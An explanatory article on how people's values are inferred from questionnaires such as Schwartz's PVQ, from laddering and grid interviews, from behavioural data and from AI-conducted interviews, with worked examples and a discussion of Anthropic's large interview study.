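# Inferring human values from interviews, elicitation tools and behavioural data

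## What it means to infer someone's values

Value inference means working out what a person treats as important in life from what they say or do. Psychologists do it with questionnaires and interviews, and economists do it from purchases. Developers of AI systems have started doing it more recently, because software that acts for people or advises them needs some account of what those people care about. The evidence about a single person often supports several different conclusions.

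Suppose Joan writes in a survey that sleep matters a great deal to her. Her phone's log shows her scrolling through a news feed past midnight on nine of the last ten nights. When an interviewer asks about the scrolling, she says she wants to keep up with the news.

The survey answer records how Joan describes herself when the question is general and she gives up nothing by answering. The log records what she did on her phone late at night, but it doesn't show whether she was following an election or had just failed to stop. In the interview she gives a reason, though she may have put it together only because somebody asked. All of this can be true of her at once. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory of values has guided hundreds of studies, points out that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. He adds that people are rarely aware of their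 values until an action brings two of them into conflict. Joan may never have weighed the news against her sleep before the interview.

### Values, preferences and wellbeing

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to guide choices. A preference ranks one option over another, such as Joan's preference for reading one more article over turning out the light. *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with an example from Schwartz, in which security and independence are values but a liking for blue ties is not. Joan's preference might express one value, such as being an informed citizen, or several, or none.

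Two people can also reach the same preference from different values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) looked for such cases by removing the justifications from people's open-ended answers, then searching for pairs of answers that meant nearly the same thing but came from people who had annotated their own values differently. In one pair, both participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, while the other participant's justification prioritized different values. One pair cannot show how common this is, but it is enough to make an answer or a click without a justification weak evidence about the value behind it.

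People choose among the options available to them, so a choice alone may not show what they value. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that a person's surroundings may constrain their action, or that they may be trading one value against another. For example, if a nurse on night shifts sleeps five hours, that does not necessarily mean the nurse considers sleep unimportant.

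Behaviour also depends on beliefs. Wyer (2005), in *Belief Formation Organization and Change*, treats a belief as an estimate of how likely a proposition is to be true. If Joan believes that six hours of sleep is plenty, she sees no harm in scrolling until half past midnight, and the log mostly reflects her opinions about health. Correcting the belief would change when she goes to sleep without changing her values. The distinction between beliefs and values is a little blurry, since Schwartz describes values as beliefs bound up with emotion, and Wyer observes that believing in free speech amounts to believing that free speech is desirable. Inferring Joan's values still requires separating what she thinks is desirable from what she thinks is true.

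Joan's wellbeing is how well her life goes for her, and a system could not determine it from her values alone, even if it had learned them perfectly. Economists have often used the satisfaction of preferences as a proxy for wellbeing. Li reports two standing objections to this, that people form preferences on bad information and that they adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Wellbeing can differ from values even when nobody has made a mistake, as when someone knowingly gives up her health for a cause.

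### Schwartz's circle

Most attempts to measure values need a list of candidate values, and the usual list comes from Schwartz. He derived it from three requirements that every human group must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of the group. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports that the original theory identified ten values, using a 56-item questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into nineteen.

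| Basic value | What it aims at | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
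| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting people or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

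The rows run in order around a circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Neighbouring values share a motive, and a single act can usually serve both. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives the example of achievement and power, since personal success tends to strengthen one's standing over others. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Pursuing novelty undermines customs, and pursuing one's own success can obstruct helping people who need it. The circle can be summarised as two oppositions, with openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism shares something with both openness to change and self-enhancement.

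Unlike a plain list, the circle predicts a pattern of correlations. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle until they reach the value it opposes most. Schwartz compared the value scores of more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3 with their agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition and positively with hedonism and universalism. He reports evidence for the same circular structure in samples from 67 nations. He argues that people differ a great deal in how they rank the values, but much less in which values they find hard to pursue together.

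Schwartz called the boundaries between the values arbitrary from the start, and the 2012 paper compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours. Where researchers draw these boundaries can change the result. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security tended to expect harm from immigration, but valuing personal security did not predict this expectation. A single security score would have hidden this difference. The refined theory drew on data from 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them university students recruited by convenience. The data separated the nineteen values and largely supported their predicted order.

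Sleep, the first thing Joan mentioned, falls into one of the gaps in the standard list. It seems to be a matter of health, and Schwartz and colleagues found that the survey item on health landed far from personal security, where one would expect it, in 45% of 255 samples. They suspect that health is a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures. Joan's scores on the list could therefore be accurate and still not clearly reflect her concern with sleep.

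### From evidence to a profile

Every method of inferring someone's values starts with evidence, adds an assumption about how the person's values produced that evidence, and ends with a value profile, a summary of what that person values.

The assumption does more of the work than people tend to notice. A questionnaire relies on Joan knowing what matters to her and answering sincerely. An interview relies on the reason she gives being the one that moved her. For choices, AI researchers mostly use a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss at length under the name Boltzmann rationality:

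P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the choice's expected utility, which is how much she wants what it would bring, averaged over the ways it might turn out. The number β sets how reliably she picks what she wants more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that she takes the best option approaches 1.

With two options, the odds of one against the other equal exp(β × the difference in utility). Joan scrolled on nine nights and slept on one, so the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If β is 1, scrolling is worth 2.2 units more to her than sleep. This estimate assumes that she tends to do what she wants. If she instead means to stop at eleven but can't pull herself away from the endless feed, she could want sleep more and still scroll on nine nights out of ten. Her behaviour alone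 cannot show which assumption is right.

Researchers have extended the formula from actions to stated comparisons between options and to sentences people say, so using statements instead of behavioural data does not avoid the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their interests systematically rather than randomly, for instance by reacting to how a question is framed. They also argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, which a ranking of options leaves out.

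Profiles come in three forms. The most common is a set of scores on a fixed list like Schwartz's, which the Portrait Values Questionnaire obtains by asking how much people resemble short descriptions of others. Scores make it easy to compare Joan with her neighbour, but they don't show when a value matters to her. The second form, a utility function, assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that a computer can work out any trade-off, including how many minutes of news make up for an hour of lost sleep. But Joan may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a single utility scale assumes people can rank every pair of options, though some values may not be comparable at all. The third form is a written statement, such as "Joan wants to understand events she may vote on, and resents reading that leaves her no wiser." A statement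 keeps the circumstances and the reason, but it is much harder to aggregate or compare with someone else's.

### Checking a profile

Retest reliability is how closely a person's answers agree when they are asked the same questions again later. If Joan rates the importance of sleep at 6 out of 6 in March and 5 in April, the agreement is good. If she rates it at 2 in April, either the question is flawed or something has changed for Joan, and it can be hard to tell which. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) distinguishes a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually shifts only over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which are flexible. Joan could therefore give a different honest answer after a bad night's sleep than she would on holiday.

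A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named for. Suppose an app computes "commitment to staying informed" from hours spent on news sites after dark. Joan's score might be almost identical every week, which would make it highly reliable, but it would lack construct validity if she was reading the news only because she couldn't sleep.

The other check is whether the profile predicts later choices. Suppose Joan's profile from March ranks sleep above news. In June her phone offers a setting that locks the feed at eleven, and the profile implies that she will switch it on. If she does, and if similar predictions hold across many people and many choices, there is some reason to trust the profile. Accurate prediction doesn't prove understanding, though, because anyone with the log could forecast that Joan will scroll tonight, and be right about nine times in ten, without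 knowing anything about her values.

### Why AI developers want profiles, and what they have used instead

An instruction covers only the cases its author thought of. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites for people, contrasts preferences with values. A preference such as "vegan options" maps directly onto a button the agent can press. A value such as universalism is harder to translate into an action, because when shopping it might mean buying from a local business, choosing the eco-friendly product, or picking the one that will last longest. An agent given only a user's preferences gets stuck when she has not stated a relevant one, while an agent given only her values has to guess how she would apply them. Developers also want an account of values to use in training and evaluating AI systems. Shen and colleagues built their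 list of 49 values partly so that developers could spot the ones they had overlooked.

Researchers have mostly pursued this aim without saying what values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) audited 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They started with four much-cited papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Two annotators then answered thirteen questions about each paper. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Some 87% relied on maximising utility, explicitly or implicitly, and 91% did not specify which group of people's values they meant.

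The way the team found its papers inflates some of these figures. In the usual form of training on human feedback, people pick the better of two model answers and the model learns to produce the kind they pick. Papers that build on that method will naturally use preferences, so the 82% and the 87% describe this dominant tradition better than they describe the whole field. The 79% is less affected, because the team had already discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Its weakness is that annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, if the 79% pools both annotators' answers, roughly two thirds of the papers would lack a definition even if every disputed paper were counted as having one. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also criticises researchers for often using the phrase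 "value alignment" imprecisely.

Whether substituting preferences for values does harm depends on the task. As Li reconstructs the reasoning, preferences are values in concrete form, so a system that matches people's preferences will also match their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept something close to this for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values on one scale. They reject it for a general assistant, which has to serve someone whose preferences change with the time and setting. For example, a news feed that learned from Joan's nine late nights would keep her up for a tenth to satisfy the preference it had recorded. Smart and colleagues would also object to replacing preferences with Schwartz scores. They argue that Schwartz's theory treats values as fixed and individual, whereas anthropologists find that values take their meaning from particular communities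 and situations.

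## Questionnaires and interviews conducted by people

Developers who want to know people's values can ask them directly, as psychologists have done for decades. The wording of the question matters a lot. Schwartz's first questionnaire had people rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives, and it worked less well with adolescents and people with less education. He then replaced the abstract values with short portraits of other people.

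### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The current version, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), has 57 portraits. Each is a sentence about what someone of the respondent's gender considers important, such as "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate their similarity to that person from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three portraits cover each of the nineteen values in the refined theory, and the raw score for a value is the mean of its three ratings.

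Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain the design of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The portraits never mention the word "values", because people may not have put theirs into words. Respondents judge how similar the person in the portrait is to them, rather than how similar they are to that person. They know only a goal of that person's, so their attention stays on goals rather than the rest of their self-image. The scale has two options for "unlike me" and four for "like me". People tend to think it looks good to find values important, so finer distinctions are needed at the upper end.

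Suppose Joan gives the three portraits for independent thought a 5, a 5 and a 4, which makes a mean of 4.67. Whether that is high depends on how she uses the scale, since some people rate nearly everything a 5. Researchers correct for this by centring:

centred score = mean rating for the value − mean rating over all 57 portraits

If Joan averages 4.0 over the whole questionnaire, her centred score for independent thought is +0.67. A neighbour who gave the same three ratings but averages 5.2 scores −0.53. The same ratings therefore place independent thought above most things for Joan and below most things for the neighbour.

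Centring suits a theory about trade-offs, because the nineteen centred scores always add up to zero, so one value can rise only if others fall. But it discards a person's overall level of rating, so someone who cares intensely about everything and someone who is lukewarm about everything can end up with the same profile. Borg and Bardi show that centred ratings reproduce Schwartz's circle more cleanly than raw ones, but also that a person's overall mean can itself be meaningful. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

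### How reliable the scores are

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items for one value agree with each other within a single sitting. For items with similar variances it is roughly

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. The nineteen values had a mean alpha of 0.70, which for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.44. Fifteen of the nineteen exceeded 0.60, the threshold chosen for such short scales, in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Personal security managed it in only 16 groups and humility in 4. Humility's mean alpha was 0.47, so its three portraits correlate at only about 0.23. Other samples show the same weak spot: *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports 0.59 for humility and 0.87 for care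 for nature.

Combining the nineteen values into the four broad groups of the circle raises the mean alpha to 0.84. Some of that increase comes from having more items per scale. Self-transcendence pools eighteen portraits, and with eighteen items, an average correlation of 0.23, as low as humility's, is enough for an alpha of 0.84. Alpha also doesn't measure retest reliability, since Joan could answer three similar items consistently today and differently in a month.

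Comparisons between countries need more care than comparisons within one. Schwartz and Cieciuch could not establish that people in different groups use the scale in the same way, and warn against comparing average scores across groups. The questionnaire also separated achievement, dominance and wealth clearly in only about half the groups. The pooled data did reproduce the predicted order of the nineteen values around the circle, and *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the questionnaire measured the nineteen values consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants.

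### How well the scores predict behaviour

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) matched each value with everyday behaviours that should express it. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the matching behaviours, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence related only marginally. Social pressure may explain part of the difference, since nearly everyone helps a sick relative, whether or not they rank benevolence highly.

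Studies of specific acts give weaker results. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) looked at studies that used general moral values to explain particular acts. The significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so the values explained at most 4% to 9% of the variation. Their own three studies also found that general moral values poorly predicted self-reported behaviour, such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. They used questionnaires about morality rather than the PVQ, but they describe research on Schwartz's values as also finding only weak to moderate effects. They suspect that even these effects are overstated, because a study that asks people to report their behaviour in general terms may only be correlating one part of their self-image with another.

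Defenders of general values reply that nobody should expect a broad disposition to show up in every act. On this view, someone who values benevolence is more alert to chances to be kind but does not take all of them. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) prompted 374 people seven times a day for a week to report what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values was to them while doing it. The 9,416 reported acts were meaningfully associated with the values that mattered to people at the time.

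Averages may also obscure results for the people to whom a value matters most. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, a study of Australian adults by Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, found that values people rated as highly important correlated significantly more strongly with behaviour one and two years later than less important values did. Looking at one value at a time also leaves out conflicts between values, so the meta-analysis *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* compared whole patterns of values behind prosocial and antisocial behaviour. It found both shared and distinct motives.

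These replies seem right, but they still leave Joan's scores a poor guide to what she will do tonight. The scores are a better guide to what she does over a year, especially for her top values.

### Steering a language model with a profile

A PVQ profile is better suited to advising Joan than to predicting what she will do. An adviser doesn't need that prediction, but does need to know which considerations should count for more when her options conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested this use in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They took the PVQ answers of 959 people in a nationally representative US sample and picked 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. They also had language models write 1,501 first-person requests for advice in which two values conflict. In one, a festival organiser has to decide whether to stage a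 windsurfing-style show that would thrill the town but could damage a bay where seagrass is recovering.

Few of a person's nineteen values bear on any one request, so the method starts by choosing among them. A language model rates the relevance of each value to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this by the person's centred score:

s = u · r

Here u is the person's score for the value and r is the value's relevance. Suppose Joan is the organiser and scores +0.8 on care for nature, +0.67 on independent thought and −0.6 on stimulation. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.8, about 0.33 and −0.6. The system selects the two highest, nature and independent thought, and puts them in the prompt with their definitions. Stimulation is relevant but unimportant to Joan, so the system lists it in the prompt as something to rank lower.

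Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined this prompt with two ways of changing the model itself. Activation steering adds a direction associated with the chosen value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The other method trains a small set of extra weights for each value, using pairs of answers in which only one answer expresses that value. The researchers ran the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the person's own on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

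| What the model received | Rank agreement with the profile | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All nineteen values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values, plus those to rank lower | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The same prompt with activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The same prompt with trained weights | 0.522 | 3.41 |

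Demographic details added almost nothing, which is strong evidence against guessing people's values from the groups they belong to. The two selected values worked better than the whole profile, and the results followed the same order with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the gain to choosing the values relevant to each request. But when they removed the clause about what to rank lower in their follow-up test, agreement fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about where the full profile had been. Choosing relevant values seems to help mainly when the model is also told what the person would give up for them.

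It is less clear how much difference a reader would notice. When 51 people rated answers for the values they expressed, the two-value prompt raised the targeted values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The raters did not judge the trained weights, which had the largest effect by the automatic measure. That measure correlated at 0.48 with human ratings, so it is informative but noisy. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask people whether advice reflected their own values, because they thought other qualities of the answer would influence their judgement. The experiment therefore shows that a profile can change which values advice expresses, but leaves open whether the changed advice would serve Joan better.

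The effect was weakest for people who put power, achievement or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults make it harder to steer in that direction. If so, these people would get advice suited to someone slightly more prosocial than they are.

### Laddering

Questionnaires that start with values leave open how those values connect to particular choices. In laddering, an interviewer starts with a choice and keeps asking why it matters until the person arrives at a value. The psychologist Dennis Hinkle developed the technique in the 1960s, and market researchers adopted it to study why people buy things. They combined it with means-end theory, according to which people want a product's attributes for their consequences, and those consequences for the sake of their values. Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman described the standard procedure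 in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988).

The interviewer first looks for a concrete preference. She can present three brands and ask how two are alike and differ from the third, or ask why the person buys one brand more often than another. Once the person names a difference, the interviewer asks which side of it they prefer and why. She then asks about each answer in turn, until the person names something they want for its own sake or has nothing to add.

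In an example from Reynolds and Gutman, a respondent preferred flavoured crisps to plain ones because of their strong taste. The respondent valued the strong taste because it meant eating fewer crisps, and wanted to eat fewer to avoid getting fat and so have a better figure. A better figure mattered for the respondent's self-esteem. A shop's records would have contained only the purchase, and most people would have guessed that the buyer simply enjoyed the flavour.

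People often get stuck partway up the ladder. Reynolds and Gutman recommend asking about a specific occasion, or about what the person would do if the product weren't available. The interviewer can also ask why the person avoids the alternative. Asking how a friend might feel about it helps when the honest answer is embarrassing. Sometimes staying silent for a moment is enough.

Analysts then code the ladders. They break each one into its elements, sort these into categories broad enough to cover different people's wording, and label each category as an attribute, a consequence or a value. The crisps ladder has two attributes (flavoured, strong taste), three consequences (eating less, not getting fat, a better figure) and one value (self-esteem). Next they count the links between elements. The crisps ladder's six elements have five direct links between neighbours and ten indirect ones, such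 as the link from strong taste to self-esteem.

Analysts count how often each category leads to each other one across all respondents, put the counts in a table, and draw the frequent links as a map. For 50 or 60 people, Reynolds and Gutman suggest keeping links that occur at least three to five times. If eleven people connect eating less with avoiding weight gain and two connect it with saving money, a cut-off of four keeps the first link and drops the second.

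The map describes a market and can mislead about individuals. Some respondents may link taste to eating less while others link eating less to self-esteem, so a complete path across the map may not match any one person's reasoning. A profile of a single person should be based on her own ladders, including the link about money that only she and one other person mentioned.

### Grids and remembered decisions

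Comparing things in threes comes from the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s to find the distinctions people use to make sense of their world. Suppose an interviewer asks Joan how two of her news sources are alike and differ from a third, and the three are a newspaper, the radio and her phone's feed. She answers that the newspaper and the radio "come to an end" and the feed doesn't. The interviewer turns this into a scale from "comes to an end" to "never finishes", has Joan rate every source on it, and repeats the exercise with other triads. Correlations between the scales then show which distinctions go together for her. Joan might discover that the sources that never finish are also the ones she trusts least. These distinctions aren't yet values, so the interviewer still has to ask which end of each scale she prefers and why, a technique called laddering.

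Other interviews start from one decision the person remembers. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s to draw out the knowledge of experts such as fire commanders. The expert recounts a difficult incident, and the interviewer helps put the events on a timeline. They then discuss what the expert noticed at each decision point, what the goals were, which options were open and what would have changed the decision. The same questions can reveal values, because the person had to give something up when making the decision. If Joan once turned down a promotion to keep her evenings free, the interviewer can ask what size of raise would have changed her mind. However, Joan now knows how things turned out, which may affect how she remembers her reasons.

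### What interviews add, and what they cost

Interviews can pick up things that have no clear place on the list, such as Joan's concern with sleep. They also preserve her own words. "I want news that comes to an end" describes what she is looking for better than a high score for independent thought does, and a designer could act on it.

Context is harder to get from a questionnaire than from an interview. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty. He would probably refuse to help a friend get a permit without due procedure, but if that friend and a stranger were both drowning, he would not toss a coin to decide whom to save. No single ranking of fairness and loyalty covers both cases, but an interviewer can ask about each. In their study, values worded for a specific context predicted behaviour somewhat better than general ones, which is some evidence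 that the extra detail is useful.

Interviewers can also find out whether a person connects an act with a value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value can influence an act only if the person believes the act expresses it. Two people may care equally about nature while only one thinks taking the train helps. Their PVQ scores would be identical, but one or two interview questions would reveal the difference.

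Reynolds and Gutman estimate that a laddering interview takes 60 to 75 minutes, so interviewing 50 people takes at least 50 hours before coding begins. At ten seconds per portrait, Joan could finish the PVQ in under ten minutes, and a computer could score it instantly.

Coders also disagree. One might file "a better figure" under health and another under social approval, and the person's profile changes with the choice. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

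κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80 of 100 statements, and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that even trained annotators reach only moderate agreement when they look for values in text. Coders can settle disagreements by discussion and publish their rules, which makes the coding more consistent but does not show that the agreed category matches what the person meant.

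The most serious objection to laddering is that it pushes people towards lofty reasons. The interviewer keeps asking why, on the theory that the answers will end in a value. Someone who bought crisps because they were by the till may feel obliged to give self-esteem as a reason. People sometimes invent reasons for what they have done, and a skilled interviewer can lead them to invent more elaborate ones.

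Defenders of laddering reply that the interviewer can accept "I just like it" and stop there. Reynolds and Gutman report that about a quarter of respondents can't produce more than one ladder, so people evidently don't always come up with reasons on demand. Researchers can also have people fill in the ladders on paper, which removes the pressure of a waiting interviewer, though a blank box still puts some pressure on them. Defenders further argue that counting links over many people filters out one person's improvisation, but it doesn't filter out clichés, since a noble reason that everybody gives will pass any cut-off. Questionnaires have the same problem, and the PVQ's scale is lopsided because people like to say that values matter to them.

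The best safeguard is probably to ask for a past occasion when the person gave something up for the supposed value. If the crisps buyer has never passed up anything else for a better figure, the value at the top of the ladder deserves less weight. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say that their steering method would accept any sufficiently defined set of values, including ones drawn from individuals, so interview results could replace PVQ scores in that method. The main obstacle is the interviewer's time, and developers have begun to use language models to do the interviewing.

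## Interviews conducted by language models

A language model can interview thousands of people in the same week, each in their own language, which removes most of the cost of an interviewer's time. Researchers still set the goals and choose a few core questions. The model asks each person these questions, generates follow-ups based on the answers, and ends the interview when a stopping rule is met. A model then sorts the transcripts into categories. Any of these steps can introduce errors into a person's value profile.

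### From the plan to the categories

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built one such system, called Anthropic Interviewer. According to Anthropic, researchers define a study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. For the tool's first test, on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) also included hypotheses about each group of participants in Claude's instructions. These could make the questions sharper but also narrower. For example, if one hypothesis is that illustrators fear for their jobs, Claude will probably ask about fear, and an illustrator who is mostly bored by the subject may never get a chance to say so.

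Fixed wording makes answers comparable, but it is awkward when the person has already covered the point. To avoid this, *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) divides the interviewing between several copies of a language model with different instructions. Before each core question, one copy checks whether the person has already answered it. If so, a second copy can reword the question, so that someone who has mentioned using AI for writing is asked which writing tasks they use it for. A third copy writes follow-up questions based on the conversation so far and examples in the interview guide. Further checks look for refusals and decide when a question has had enough follow-ups. If the first check wrongly concludes that someone has already said what they want from the news, that person gets a narrower question than everyone else, and their answer is no longer comparable with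 the others.

Follow-up questions matter most in an interview about values, because a person's first answer is often only a preference. Suppose Joan says she reads the feed at night to keep up. An interviewer who asks "Why is being informed so important to you?" assumes that keeping up matters to her, while one who asks "What were you reading last night?" leaves that open.

In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in interviews with 450 people. They ran five AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. All five used the same underlying model, so the differences between them came mainly from how their designers had organised the interview. The interviewer that drew out the most relevant material covered every subtopic, asked for an example when an answer was thin,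 and made clear when it was moving on.

In the interviews that participants rated worst, the most common failure was repetition. One interviewer, in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2025), tended to repeat a question when an answer seemed insufficient. A participant told it that this was the sixth time it had asked the same question, and that the answer was no. A less stubborn participant might have made up a reason to get to the next question, and that reason would have looked like any other in the transcript.

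Interviews become repetitive partly because they go on too long. In pilot tests, Ivey and colleagues found that participants could get stuck with an interviewer that had run out of questions, so they gave all five interviewers a way to end the conversation. Other designs cap the number of follow-ups, but a low cap risks ending the interview after the person has stated a preference and before they have explained why it matters.

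After the interviews, a model can classify thousands of transcripts in the time a person would need for a few. On some judgements, it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. Ivey and colleagues had three experts rate features such as whether a question was leading. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance, and a model's agreement with their median rating ranged from 0.60 to 0.80.

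That check was possible because the researchers had the transcripts. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, mostly had summaries written by the interviewing model. Of the 66 submissions they analysed, two were about a different topic from the one recorded in the participant's questionnaire. Mismatches like these are easy to notice, but if a summary had left out the participant's main reason, nobody could have known from reading it.

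### The 81,000 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to its AI interviewer about what they wanted from AI. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had done so, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted (*What 81,000 people want from AI*, 2026). The largest earlier ones it found had about 60,000 participants.

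One respondent published their conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer asked what they would have AI help with if it could help with anything in their life. The respondent chose researching, organising and planning, because small tasks kept them from the important part of their side projects. The interviewer asked what handing over those tasks would free them to do, and they said they wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony" without having to know every instrument. When the interviewer asked why that role mattered, the respondent said they cared how things were made and wanted AI to collaborate in their work without replacing them. These two follow-up questions moved the conversation from small tasks to something like craftsmanship, much as laddering does.

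Across the study as a whole, asking what the wish would make possible also changed what people said they wanted. Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity but turned out to want a better life outside work. For example, a wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

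Claude then read the interviews and assigned each person's wish to a single primary category.

| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence: handing over routine tasks to do more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation: growth, wellbeing, emotional support | 13.7% |
| Life management: schedules, organisation, less mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom: more time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
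| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation: progress on disease, poverty, climate and the like | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

About 1% of respondents described no wish. Roughly a third wished for life management, time freedom or financial independence, which Anthropic groups as ways of making room for life. A little over a quarter wished for professional excellence or entrepreneurship, the two categories about better work.

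Later in the interview, Claude asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values. Answers to this question could count towards several categories, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). About 11% had no concerns. Hopes and fears often went together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

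### How far the categories reveal values

The categories describe wishes, and the same wish can come from different values. A software engineer in Poland hoped most of all that AI would help find a cure for his or her daughter's neural disorder. Claude classified the answer as societal transformation, which Anthropic defines as seeking broad human flourishing rather than personal gain. In Schwartz's terms, though, a parent's concern for a child is closer to benevolence than to universalism. Similarly, some respondents in East Asia wanted financial independence to look after their parents, but they would have been put in the same category if they had wanted the money for luxuries.

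Allowing only one category per person discards further information. The respondent who wanted to be a conductor could plausibly fit under life management, professional excellence or creative expression. None of these labels would cover the concern with staying in control, which came up throughout the conversation.

A large sample doesn't reduce errors of this kind. If the 80,508 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the largest category would be under 0.3 percentage points. But if Claude had mistakenly put a tenth of the people who wanted time freedom into the professional excellence category, both categories' shares would be off by about 1.2 points. The scope of a category can matter even more. When asked about their concerns, 27% of people mentioned unreliability, but when Claude searched whole interviews, it found that 37% complained that unreliability got in the way of good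 decisions.

The main text of the 2026 study gives no figures for how often human coders agreed with Claude's classifications. In 2025, Anthropic published such figures for a different study, of emotional conversations with Claude. People and Claude agreed on 93.9% of judgements in one screening task, but on only 84.3% when classifying the type of emotional conversation. These are raw percentages, without kappa's correction for chance, and they don't apply to the 2026 study's nine categories of wishes. That study needs its own check, preferably by coders who read the original languages.

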